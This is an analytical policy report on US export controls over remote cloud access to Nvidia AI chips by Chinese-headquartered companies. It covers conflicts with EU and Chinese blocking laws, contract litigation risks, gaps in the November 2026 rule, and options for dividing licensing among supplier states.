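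The United States has fewer connections on which to base jurisdiction when a customer uses a chip remotely, because the chip itself doesn't move. The table compares four cases that the November rule could affect, assuming the customer is the Shanghai group's subsidiary.

| Transaction | Connection with US territory | Does the provider need new US technology? | Security argument |
|---|---|---|---|
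| A supplier ships chips from California to Malaysia | Direct | Yes | Available |
| A factory ships H100s from Taiwan to Malaysia | Through designs and machines exported earlier | Yes | Available |
| The provider gives the customer chips it already has | None today | No | Available |
| The provider continues a rental that began in 2024 | None today | No | Weaker, because US law had allowed it |

Remote access helps the American case in one respect. When BIS controls a shipment, it often has to guess who will eventually use the chip and for what, whereas it knows the customer and the amount of computing power when it controls a change of user. BIS has also exempted commercial recommender systems, which makes the rule look more like a security measure. The headquarters test makes it look less like one, because it also covers companies that pose no military threat.

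The other arguments are weaker in this case. Once the Japanese provider has its chips, the United States can no longer make the sale conditional on who uses them. It can only threaten to withhold future chips. If the provider signed a promise in 2024 to follow US export rules, it did so before those rules barred the rental. The provider could argue that it never agreed to the new restriction, and BIS could answer that the promise covered later changes to the rules.

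The provider's expectations matter too. A draft American restatement of the law, which the Communities cited in 1982, listed "justified expectations" among the factors to weigh before a state regulates conduct abroad. One of Europe's main complaints about the pipeline ban was that it interrupted existing contracts. BIS has reduced this problem by giving data centres 90 days to obtain a licence, but a provider that planned its business around a long rental may still lose that rental.

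Other states have a stronger claim to regulate remote use of a machine than its shipment. A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia crosses a border, and export controls have always dealt with such crossings. When a Japanese company lets a Singapore company use a machine in Malaysia, the machine stays under Malaysian jurisdiction, and Japan and Singapore each have jurisdiction over their own company.

For chips already in place, the American case depends almost entirely on the protective principle, which is its most disputed part. Malaysia could remove most of the difficulty by consenting, since one state may regulate conduct in another with that state's agreement. Its trade minister has told data centres to comply with the US rules, which is close to consent. But the government has also asked Washington what those rules require when a data centre serves third parties, so it can hardly have agreed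 to those requirements already.

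## What happens when two states give a provider opposite orders?

When the United States forbids a service that Malaysia merely allows, the provider can obey both states by refusing the customer. But if another state forbids that refusal, the provider must break one of the two laws unless one of the governments grants it an exception.

A signed contract can make refusal much harder. Malaysian law does not oblige the Japanese provider to rent its H100s to the Shanghai group. But if the provider has promised them to the group's subsidiary for a year, the subsidiary can sue if it stops early. If the court awards damages, the provider can pay them and still obey US law. But it cannot obey both the court and US law if the court orders it to keep the machines running, as the Dutch court ordered Sensor to deliver in the pipeline dispute.

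The table assumes that US law forbids the service without a licence.

| What the other state does | Can the provider obey both? |
|---|---|
| Allows the service | Yes, by refusing the customer |
| Requires its own licence for the same shipment | Yes, by getting both licences or not shipping |
| Awards the customer damages for the refusal | Yes, by paying |
| Orders the provider to continue the service | No, unless it gets a US licence |
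| Forbids companies to comply with the US rule | No, unless one of the states makes an exception |

Most conflicts over chips so far have been of the kind in the first two rows. Direct clashes between public laws have arisen mainly over US sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

### The EU blocking statute

A blocking statute forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws, or lets them recover losses those laws cause. In 1996 the EU adopted one, Regulation 2271/96, after the US Congress passed laws penalising foreign companies for doing business with Cuba or Iran.

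Article 5 of the EU Blocking Statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, and Article 6 lets them recover damages. Willkie's *European Court of Justice issues judgment interpreting EU Blocking Statute* (2022) explains that, under Article 4, the EU does not recognise foreign judgments and administrative decisions that enforce those laws. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if disobeying those laws would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.

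The annex lists US measures on Cuba and Iran but not the EAR. A German provider can therefore follow the November rule and refuse the Shanghai group without breaching Article 5. The regulation doesn't bind the Japanese provider's business in Malaysia.

The history of the list probably explains the omission. The EU wanted to protect trade that its own policy allowed, and in 2018 it updated the Iran entries because it still supported the nuclear deal that the United States had just left. European governments don't similarly object to export controls on sensitive technology, since they run such controls themselves. Listing the entire EAR would also bar European manufacturers from complying with the reexport conditions on the American parts they buy.

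The Commission can add laws to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It could list the new control on data centres without listing the rest of the EAR, so the current omission is a political choice that the EU could reverse.

### What the EU court decided in Bank Melli

*Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (case C-124/20) shows what such a listing would mean for a cloud provider. After leaving the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the United States put the state-owned Bank Melli back on its sanctions list. One of the laws in the EU annex penalises even non-American companies that deal with anyone on that list.

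Telekom Deutschland supplied the telephone and internet lines that the bank's Hamburg branch needed to do business. Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions* recounts that Telekom ended all the bank's contracts before they expired, without giving reasons or asking the Commission for permission. The bank argued that the terminations breached Article 5 and were therefore void under section 134 of the German Civil Code, according to Linklaters' *The CJEU rules on the interpretation of Article 5*.

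The first German court ordered Telekom to keep the lines open until the ordinary notice period ended, but accepted an ordinary termination after that. The appeal court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice. Its Advocate General, who advises the judges, took a much stricter view. As Polieri and Nazar summarise it, a termination is invalid unless the company can justify it by something other than US sanctions.

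In December 2021 the Court took a position between the two. Its main holdings were these:

- Article 5 applies even if no US authority has ordered the company to do anything.
- A company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed law, it has to prove that it wasn't.
- A national court may annul the termination, unless that would have disproportionate effects on the company.

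The last holding matters most in practice. Reuters' *EU firms can scrap Iran deals if U.S. sanctions' costs too high* (2021) notes that Deutsche Telekom, the parent group, makes about half its turnover in the United States. Its potential losses there were far larger than what a bank branch would pay for telephone lines. A company thus has a better case for obeying American law the more it depends on the American market, even though the statute was meant to resist that pressure.

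The Court limited the damage by letting judges weigh whether the company had asked the Commission for permission. But according to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20*, the German appeal court thought that the Commission rarely gave permission and that a risk of economic loss alone was not enough to get it. A company that asks and is refused may find it harder to claim that it stopped the service for some other reason.

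### China's blocking rules

China began building its own system in 2020 and expanded it sharply in 2026. The table draws on Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

| Instrument | Date | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List | September 2020 | Restrictions on foreign companies that cut off Chinese ones without a commercial reason |
| Blocking rules | January 2021 | Orders forbidding people and companies in China to comply with a named foreign measure |
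| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | June 2021 | Counter-sanctions, and lawsuits by Chinese parties against those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures |
| Decree 834, on supply chains | Spring 2026 | Action against foreigners who disrupt Chinese supply chains or unlawfully collect information about them in China |
| Decree 835, on foreign jurisdiction | April 2026 | A ban on carrying out foreign measures that China identifies as improper, and a blacklist of those who promote them |

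The State Council, China's cabinet, also issued provisions in March 2025 for applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

China's Ministry of Commerce first used the blocking rules on 2 May 2026, when it forbade Chinese citizens and companies to recognise, enforce or comply with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries. The United States had accused the refineries of buying Iranian oil, frozen their assets and banned dealings with them. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the ministry's order also binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries, whatever their global policies require. A bank in Shanghai therefore breaks Chinese law if it freezes a refinery's account and risks US penalties if it doesn't.

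Two weeks later China used Decree 835 against an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. The EU had reportedly asked Chinese banks for extensive records held in China, and Beijing forbade anyone to help.

Decree 835 is the more serious threat to the Japanese provider, because it isn't clearly limited to people in China. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, China can freeze a blacklisted foreign company's assets in China, fine the company, stop its imports and exports, and forbid Chinese companies to deal with it. China can also apply these measures to companies that the blacklisted company controls.

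The decree also lets some parties apply for permission to comply with a foreign measure, but the translated text of Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) limits this to "Chinese citizens or organizations". A Chinese subsidiary of the Japanese provider could presumably apply, but the provider itself has no stated way to do so.

Officials deciding whether a foreign measure is improper must consider whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the state that regulates it. This test is close to the "genuine connection" of customary international law, and China could easily use it against an American claim based on machines in a Taiwanese factory. But under Article 4, China claims the same power over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate nexus" to China. Where two states claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, the article suggests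 treaties, diplomacy or talks between the agencies concerned.

A provider could run into these laws before it refuses any customer. BIS expects it to investigate who owns its customers, and some of the ownership records may be in China. Morrison Foerster advises companies to check Chinese law before they give a foreign authority information from China. If a customer's owners can't lawfully hand over their records, the provider may be unable to satisfy BIS even if it is willing to serve the customer.

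### China's own controls on foreign-made goods

In October 2025 China announced export controls that adopted the American method of regulating foreign-made products. They covered certain products made with Chinese rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and chip-making. A foreign product could need a Chinese licence if the listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, or if its maker had used certain Chinese rare-earth technology. The first test resembles the US de minimis rule and the second the FDPR.

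The Chinese threshold was far lower than the American one. A $200,000 server would have reached it with $200 of listed materials, whereas the usual American limit of 25 per cent allows $50,000 of controlled US content.

After trade talks with Washington, China suspended these rules for a year. On 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension was due to end, Beijing extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Older controls remain in force. Since April 2025, exporters have needed case-by-case licences for seven other rare earths, including two used in high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

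China has also suspended its near-total ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

If the October rules came into force, they would not by themselves give anyone opposite orders. A manufacturer might need both a Chinese and a US licence to ship the same server, and could obey both states by not shipping it. But Beijing could refuse licences to companies that turned away Chinese customers, which would punish them for complying with US law without formally prohibiting it.

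### Beijing's reaction to the November rule

On 17 November, the day after the United States announced its rule on remote access, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way".

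Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. That complaint closely matches the purpose of the 2021 blocking rules, which Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* describes as aimed at foreign laws that restrict Chinese parties' trade with third countries. A Shanghai group that loses access to Japanese-owned servers in Malaysia fits this description well.

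As far as the public record shows, China had not gone further and issued an order against the rule by early December. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule, and that Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027.

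China can respond before the US deadline, because both of its suspensions end in January and existing data centre services have until 17 February to get their US licences. It can let its own controls return, or extend the truce again and see whether BIS punishes anyone.

### How a provider can get out

A licence is the cleanest solution. If BIS lets the Japanese provider serve the Shanghai group, the provider no longer has a reason to refuse and can obey a Chinese order against refusing without breaking US law. BIS has promised to review applications case by case, so applying is worthwhile. The EU and Chinese exceptions instead allow a company to follow the foreign law.

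A provider can also divide its business into regional companies, with a Chinese company serving Chinese customers under Chinese law. This can limit how much of the group's property a court or government can seize. Dividing the business helps less with H100s, because they stay subject to the EAR whichever subsidiary owns them.

A local subsidiary is also easy to sue. The Chinese energy company Haiyue sent about $40 million through two American banks in 2023 to pay for oil, but the money never arrived. The banks later told Haiyue that they had frozen the funds or released them to the US Treasury's sanctions office. In early 2026 Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai, and both cases are pending.

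The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, shows how a divided company can come under pressure from both countries. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block Nexperia's decisions, China stopped Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting certain parts, and a Dutch court put nearly all of Wingtech's votes in Nexperia under an administrator. Wingtech has since sued in China for about $1.2 billion. It also wants the Chinese court to order the defendants to help end the Dutch measures or hand over all of Nexperia's shares.

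A provider that leaves a market avoids future conflicts there, but it still has to answer for the contracts it ends early. This would apply to the Japanese provider if it stopped serving all Chinese groups.

### When foreign law makes a contract unlawful

Courts generally give most weight to the law of the place where a party has to perform. In *Ralli Brothers v. Compañía Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), a ship's charterer had agreed to pay freight in Barcelona at a rate above a Spanish legal limit. The English Court of Appeal refused to make the charterer pay the excess. Courts in Singapore recognise the same principle, and EU law lets judges give effect to a prohibition in the country where the contract has to be performed.

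The principle gives the Japanese provider little help, because the provider performs the contract in Malaysia, where renting out the chips is legal, and the prohibition comes from the United States. Unless US law governs the contract, the provider will need a clause that excuses it when foreign export law prevents performance.

The wording of that clause can decide the case. In *Kuvera Resources v. JPMorgan Chase* (2023), a bank's contract excused it from payments that US sanctions forbade. The bank refused to pay because it suspected a ship had Syrian owners. Singapore's Court of Appeal held the bank liable because it had shown only a risk that the sanctions applied, not that they did.

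A provider that acts out of caution faces the same danger under the November rule, especially if it ends a rental that began in 2024, whose legal status is disputed. A contract clause that applies only when performance is "unlawful" might not cover the threat of losing future chips. A clause that also covers a serious risk of losing access to US technology probably would.

### If the Shanghai parent sues

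Suppose the rental began in 2024 under a contract governed by Singapore law. The Japanese provider cannot get a US licence and cuts off the machines on 17 February 2027, six months before the contract ends.

The Singapore subsidiary signed the contract, so it would normally bring the contract claim. It would argue that no law required the provider to stop. The provider would point to its export clause and any licence application it had made. If the provider had never applied for a licence, the subsidiary could say that it hadn't tried to keep its promise.

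The parent has no contract with the provider, but Chinese law may give it a claim. It could sue in Shanghai under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, as Haiyue did, and argue that the provider had carried out a discriminatory American measure. A claim under Decree 835 would be harder for now, because Reed Smith says the right to sue applies to measures that China has formally identified. If Beijing identified the November rule, the parent's case would be much stronger. According to China Daily, the authorities would also guide and support such lawsuits.

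Winning in Shanghai might bring the parent little money. The court could seize any property the provider had in China. Japanese courts have refused to enforce Chinese judgments because Chinese courts don't enforce Japanese ones, so the provider's assets in Japan would be fairly safe. The same judgment could be very expensive for a provider with a large Chinese business.

A provider usually loses less by obeying the United States. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, the last six months of the contract would be worth about $8.7 million (1,000 chips × 24 hours × 182 days × $2). The provider could pay that and stay in business, but it could not operate for long without new Nvidia hardware. Foreign banks and insurers make a similar calculation about US sanctions. According to Stephenson Harwood, they often drop a sanctioned company for fear of losing access to the American financial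 system.

China can change that calculation for companies that depend on its customers, factories or rare earths. A Japanese electronics group that runs a small cloud business and buys most of its magnets from China has more to fear from Beijing than a company that only rents out servers. The electronics group might keep the Shanghai group as a customer and give up Nvidia chips, or sell the cloud business before either government forces it to choose.

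## Which cloud services does no export law reach?

Malaysia, Japan, Singapore, the EU and the UK do not require an export license for renting computing power to ordinary commercial customers. If US law doesn't apply to such a rental either, usually no export law does.

Until 19 November 2026, nearly all commercial cloud rentals fell outside export law. US law now covers the largest ones abroad. It still leaves out small services, exempt uses, some customers with Chinese shareholders, most access to finished AI models, and every data centre in the United States. Bans on particular customers and uses still apply in these cases, so an American company may not knowingly support Chinese military intelligence, however few chips it rents out.

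### Large rentals before the November rule

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, was getting access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in Indonesia. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought the servers containing the chips from Aivres, an American server maker, for about $100 million. Inspur, a Chinese company on the US Entity List, held a stake in Aivres.

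The sale and the rental both appear to have been lawful. The buyer was Indonesian, and the Commerce Department was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for Indonesia. The rental moved no chips, and BIS had treated computing power as outside the EAR since 2009. Under the arrangement, Indonesia imported chips but did not export any. Use for weapons or military intelligence could have changed the result under US law.

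BIS might still object to the original sale if Indosat ordered the servers because INF Tech had agreed to rent them. That objection would rely on the older headquarters test, which BIS confirmed in its May guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Indosat could answer that it bought, owned and received the servers itself.

The November rule would change the result. At 36,000 TPP each, 2,300 Blackwell chips supply about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the 12 million threshold. The same shipment today would trigger both the five-country requirement and the data-centre control. If the service is still running, Indosat needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to avoid the threatened restrictions on future exports.

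The Japanese company Datasection ran a larger service. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the Chinese internet group, had access to many of Datasection's roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips, including chips in Osaka. US law required no licence to send the chips to an ordinary Japanese buyer, and Japanese law did not require one to rent them out.

A new shipment to Osaka would need a licence because Tencent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. The destination would still not require one, since Japan is not among the five countries. Even 1,500 of the chips would supply 54 million TPP. Datasection could avoid the requirement for any part of the service that Tencent used only for a commercial recommender system, but not for any part used to train a general language model.

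The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the United States blacklisted on 24 November, combines lawful business with alleged violations. Garekar reports that Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-east Asia. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that the company is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. Before November, such sales alone, including to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent, would not have broken US export law.

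The more serious allegations concern the movement of chips and the paperwork for servers. Megaspeed denies diverting Nvidia chips to China. If it did send restricted chips there without a licence, it broke US law, no matter who had been renting them. Singapore's investigation into possible false declarations doesn't depend on whether remote access was legal either.

The new rule greatly affects Megaspeed's rentals, because a service above the threshold to a Chinese group now needs a licence. Unlicensed shipments to China were already illegal, so the rule has less effect on smuggling, though it does give BIS a chance to ask questions before servers reach Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia.

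### The review that Kimi K3 prompted

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips, and of accessing the same chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Within days BIS's enforcement arm began reviewing how Chinese AI companies use Nvidia chips abroad. This account comes from *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), which is based on Bloomberg's reporting of 7 August.

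The official accused Moonshot of buying restricted chips, which would be a violation, and of a rental that was normally legal. No one could tell from Kimi K3's performance which method Moonshot had used, or how much of each.

BIS's reviewers were listing countries with black markets that moved restricted chips into China, which is ordinary enforcement work. They were also listing countries with restricted chips that Chinese companies used remotely. BIS generally could not punish the companies for remote use, so the second list was more useful for writing a new rule than for bringing cases.

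By 28 August the US administration was considering a rule aimed at remote access to AI servers through Thailand and Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. The Commerce Department was expected to show it to trade groups as early as September. Commerce had already shelved several draft rules, including one to restrict sales to Malaysia and Thailand. In March it had withdrawn a plan for tiered chip licences a little over a week after announcing it, because the American AI industry objected.

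Both articles reported doubts about whether the department had the power to regulate cloud services. BIS reduced that problem in November by requiring a licence for the chips but not for the rental itself. That choice also explains several of the remaining gaps, since a service can fall outside the rule just because nobody exports or transfers a chip.

### How much do Chinese companies rent abroad?

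When it announced the rule, BIS did not say how much computing power was at stake (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). IAPS cites the best available figure, which is the equivalent of 670,000 H100s.

If rentals add about 60 per cent to China's other computing power, as IAPS calculates, they make up three-eighths of the total (60 ÷ 160), and the rest equals about 1.1 million H100s. Closing the whole rental market would be a serious loss for Chinese developers but would leave them with most of their computing power.

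The documented cases account for little of that estimate. Measured by TPP, INF Tech's 2,300 chips equal about 5,200 H100s, and Datasection's 15,000 equal about 34,000. Even if Tencent used all of Datasection's chips, the two services together would make up about 6 per cent of the estimated 670,000. Megaspeed and other providers may supply much of the difference, but the estimate could also be too high.

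According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), data from the research firm SemiAnalysis show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. This figure covers chips inside China, so it doesn't include the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

SemiAnalysis has also tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The amount of hardware behind that sum depends on the length of the contracts. At an assumed $2 an hour, one H100 costs $17,520 a year:

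$12.58 billion ÷ $17,520 = about 718,000 H100s for one year

If the contracts ran for three years, the same money would rent about 239,000 chips. Neither number measures the whole market, since some services have continued and some of the delayed business may have involved data centres not yet built. But they suggest that offshore rental involved hundreds of thousands of chips, which fits the IAPS figure.

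It is also unknown how many chips Chinese groups own abroad. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it is unclear how many were shipped during the year when companies were unsure whether the older headquarters test still applied. An estimate of China's offshore computing power should include these chips, but an estimate of rentals should not.

### What the November rule leaves out

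The table assumes that the provider has no reason to suspect a forbidden military or weapons use, and that no listed company takes part.

| Service | Does the data-centre control apply? | What else could require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s in Malaysia for the Shanghai group | No, because they supply 11.1 million TPP | Shipping the chips to Malaysia |
| 5,000 H100s in Osaka for the group's commercial recommender system | No | Normally nothing |
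| 15,000 slower chips in Osaka with a TPP of 1,000 each | No, because none is a listed advanced chip | Normally nothing |
| 1,000 H100s in Osaka for a Singapore company with Chinese shareholders but no parent | Probably not | Normally nothing |
| A finished AI model in Osaka that thousands of customers share | Probably not | A BIS letter about that particular model |
| 1,000 H100s in Virginia for the Shanghai group | No | Normally nothing |

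A customer can do a good deal below the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.79 million hours of chip time. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At the same rate, 757 H100s, the most that fit under the threshold, would need about five months:

2,790,000 hours ÷ 757 chips ÷ 24 = about 154 days

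V3 is now an old model, and the figure leaves out the experiments before the final run. Matching the strongest models of late 2026 would take far more computing power. The threshold therefore limits competition at the frontier much more than it limits the development of useful models.

BIS applies the threshold to a data centre or a group of linked data centres, not to everything a customer rents around the world. Counting a customer's worldwide rentals would be hard while BIS places the duty on suppliers and providers. The Japanese provider, for example, knows how many chips it has assigned to the Shanghai group, but it can't see how many its competitors have assigned.

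The exemption for recommender systems has no upper limit, so it could cover much larger services. The exemption will be hard to apply to a model that a company uses both to rank videos and to answer users' questions.

Morrison Foerster also ask how this exemption fits with the February deadline for existing services. A provider whose only Chinese-headquartered customer runs a recommender system would reasonably expect the exemption to cover its existing service. Otherwise, BIS would require a licence to continue a service that a competitor could start without one.

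The control also leaves out some hardware. The chips and computers that Morrison Foerster lists as covered all belong to the EAR's advanced-computing categories. Adding up the TPP of many weaker chips does not make them count as an advanced chip. The rule also doesn't cover chips outside US jurisdiction, though few of the powerful chips now in public clouds seem to be outside it.

The headquarters test is harder to apply when ownership is shared. Suppose a Malaysian company and the Shanghai group each own half of a joint venture headquartered in Kuala Lumpur. The venture's own head office doesn't meet the test, so the result depends on whether the Shanghai group counts as its ultimate parent. But if the venture used the chips to train a model on the group's behalf, the provider would be supplying computing power "for" the group, and the control could apply whoever owned the venture.

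A related problem arises when the provider is Chinese. Suppose a Shanghai cloud company already has 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents them only to Malaysian shops. Its headquarters would trigger the older test if it ordered more chips, but its customers do not meet the test in the new control. The better reading is that the data centre supplies its computing power to the shops, at least while the Shanghai company keeps none for itself, though BIS could argue that a company always has access to its own machines.

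### Access to finished AI models

A customer can get a model's answers without renting chips, by sending questions over the internet to a model that another company has trained. The provider decides which machines answer the questions.

The November rule covers "direct or indirect access" to significant computing power, and BIS wants to restrict the running of advanced models as well as their training. If the Japanese provider reserved 1,000 H100s for the Shanghai group's questions, BIS would have a good argument that the group had indirect access to all of them. In an ordinary shared service, by contrast, if the group accounted for 5 per cent of the work on those chips, its share would be about 0.8 million TPP.

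The rule might still apply to a shared service if BIS added up the shares of all Chinese-headquartered customers. This would be awkward, because demand for a chatbot changes by the minute and no customer is assigned particular chips. A provider can count the H100s in a rental contract before signing, but may learn a chatbot customer's share only afterwards.

The older law on software gives BIS little basis for controlling hosted services. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS does not consider using hosted software an export as long as the user cannot download the program and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. A typical AI chatbot meets those conditions.

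BIS also removed the special export classification for AI model weights in November, when it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had never enforced the control on weights. Developers no longer have to consider that classification before sending a finished model abroad, but end-use controls and individual BIS letters can still apply, as in Anthropic's case.

This gap partly undermines the control on chips. A Shanghai company can use an American model to write software or analyse documents without having the hardware to train its own. It can also train its own model on the answers, which may reduce the computing power it needs. But the developer keeps the weights and can refuse questions or close the account.

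### Data centres inside the United States

BIS says in one place that the new control covers data centres "wherever located" and in another that it covers "overseas data centers". The difference has little effect, because delivering H100s from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

The Shanghai group can therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing an export licence for the chips or the rental. This gap for chips inside the United States could be very large, because the country has almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters.

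Chips in the United States can still affect whether a shipment abroad needs a licence. Suppose a US cloud company assigns the Shanghai group 500 H100s in Virginia and 500 in Malaysia as one pool. Morrison Foerster's description of linked data centres does not exclude American sites. If BIS counts both sites, the total is 15.8 million TPP, and a shipment to Malaysia may need a licence even though the 500 chips there are below the threshold on their own. The company could supply all 1,000 chips from Virginia without a licence.

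BIS has less need to require an export licence in Virginia because American authorities can inspect the building, demand records and order a company to stop. They must still identify the customer and have a legal reason to act. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power, which it now lacks, to license the rental itself.

### Should governments leave the gaps open?

The first argument for closing these gaps is that, according to BIS, Chinese companies could use the computing power for weapons development, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on the CCP has said that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". But a control on sales loses much of its effect if the same companies can rent hundreds of thousands of chips.

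The best argument for allowing rentals is that the provider can still cut off access to the chips. This advantage depends on timing, because once a customer has trained a model and downloaded its weights, closing the account will not remove the model.

A cut-off has more effect on a company that needs rented chips every day to run a service. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run their finished models abroad. The United States would then have more influence over their foreign customers' access and less over the creation of new models. Large services running these models abroad would still need chips covered by a licence.

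Rentals also earn money for providers and, indirectly, for Nvidia. The $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled business gives some idea of the amount, but providers may recover some of it by getting licences or finding other customers. If chips remain scarce, an American or Japanese developer may rent the machines that a Chinese company gives up. Providers that built in Malaysia specifically for Chinese customers are more exposed, because those customers may be harder to replace.

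The effect on a rival supply chain is the hardest to judge. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips keeps writing software for them and has less reason to help Huawei improve its chips. Without rentals, the developer has to buy Chinese chips, use smuggled foreign ones or do less. But more demand doesn't immediately produce more Chinese chips if the factories are already at capacity. Beijing wants independence from American technology whether or not rentals continue, so allowing them would probably slow that effort rather than stop it.

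These arguments favour licensing large foreign rentals over ignoring or banning them. A licence lets BIS identify the customer, attach conditions and preserve some of the revenue. That advantage disappears if BIS refuses nearly every application. BIS promised case-by-case review in November, but the public record does not yet show how it will decide.

The smaller gaps are easier to defend. A lower threshold would bring in many ordinary businesses and give BIS more applications to read, for a modest gain in security. Leaving out American data centres is harder to justify on grounds of consistency, although the United States can supervise them more closely than data centres in Malaysia. But a provider in Virginia has no general duty under the export rules to tell BIS that a Shanghai company has rented 1,000 H100s, so the government may not know about an account it would want closed.

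## How could supplier states divide the responsibility?

Of the five states connected to the example service, only the United States has a licence requirement aimed at rented chips, and it wrote that requirement alone. It could share the responsibility with a supplier coalition, in which states that make advanced chips, or the tools and parts for them, coordinate their export controls. The members would then have to agree on which of them decides whether the Japanese provider may rent the Shanghai group 1,000 H100s in Malaysia.

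Supplier states could give the licensing decision to the chip's state of origin, the host state or the provider's home state. Alternatively, they could let one lead state decide and promise to accept its decision. Any such arrangement should leave few services uncontrolled and require the provider to apply for a license only once. The deciding state must be able to identify the customer and punish a provider that disobeys, and the other states must have agreed to let it decide.

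### Licensing by the chip's state of origin

This arrangement is the closest to the present system. In the example, BIS would make one decision when the chips left Taiwan and another if the provider later changed tenants. The Shanghai group could not avoid BIS control by choosing another host or provider, as long as it wanted Nvidia chips.

Origin is hard to define because the H100's designer, factory and machine suppliers are in different countries. The coalition would have to choose which of them determines origin, and the designer's headquarters is probably the simplest choice, because a buyer can usually tell who designed a chip. Japan would then license a chip that a Tokyo company designed and a South Korean factory made. The United States now claims jurisdiction over that chip too, through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), and would have to give up that claim so that the Tokyo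 company didn't need two licences.

BIS is also poorly placed to identify the tenant. It can see who ordered the chips, but it relies on the provider's reports from Malaysia to identify later customers. Its main penalty is withholding future chips, which deters a cloud company that plans to stay in business but has little effect on a shell company set up to buy a single batch of servers.

### Licensing by the host state

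Malaysia could pass a law that requires a licence for the rental itself. The law could cover every chip already in the country, whoever designed it, and Malaysian inspectors could enforce it on site.

Licensing by the host state is harder when a service spans two hosts. Suppose the provider offers the Shanghai group 400 H100s in Malaysia and 600 in Osaka as one pool, and both host states have copied the American threshold of 12 million TPP. Malaysia counts 6.3 million and Japan counts 9.5 million, so neither requires a licence, although the service totals 15.8 million. If they abolish the threshold, the provider needs two licences. The hosts could exchange figures and add them up, but they would then need a rule for which of them decides.

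Hosts also know that a customer can move its program and data to a host outside the coalition. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, renting out 1,000 H100s brings in about $17.5 million a year. A host that refuses the rental loses its share of that revenue, while most of the security benefit goes to other countries.

### Licensing by the provider's home state

Japan could make the Japanese provider apply to Tokyo for permission before it rents to the Shanghai group anywhere. Japanese officials could demand the company's contracts and usage records for all its sites, so they would see the whole pool of 1,000 chips. Japan needs no other state's consent to bind a Japanese company, although Malaysia may resent losing a tenant that its own law allows.

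Three American companies dominate the cloud market, so a few home states could cover most of the industry. But they could still miss major cases involving Chinese customers. The providers in the largest reported ones were Indosat of Indonesia, Datasection of Japan and Megaspeed of Singapore. A coalition of the United States, the EU and Japan would have covered only Datasection.

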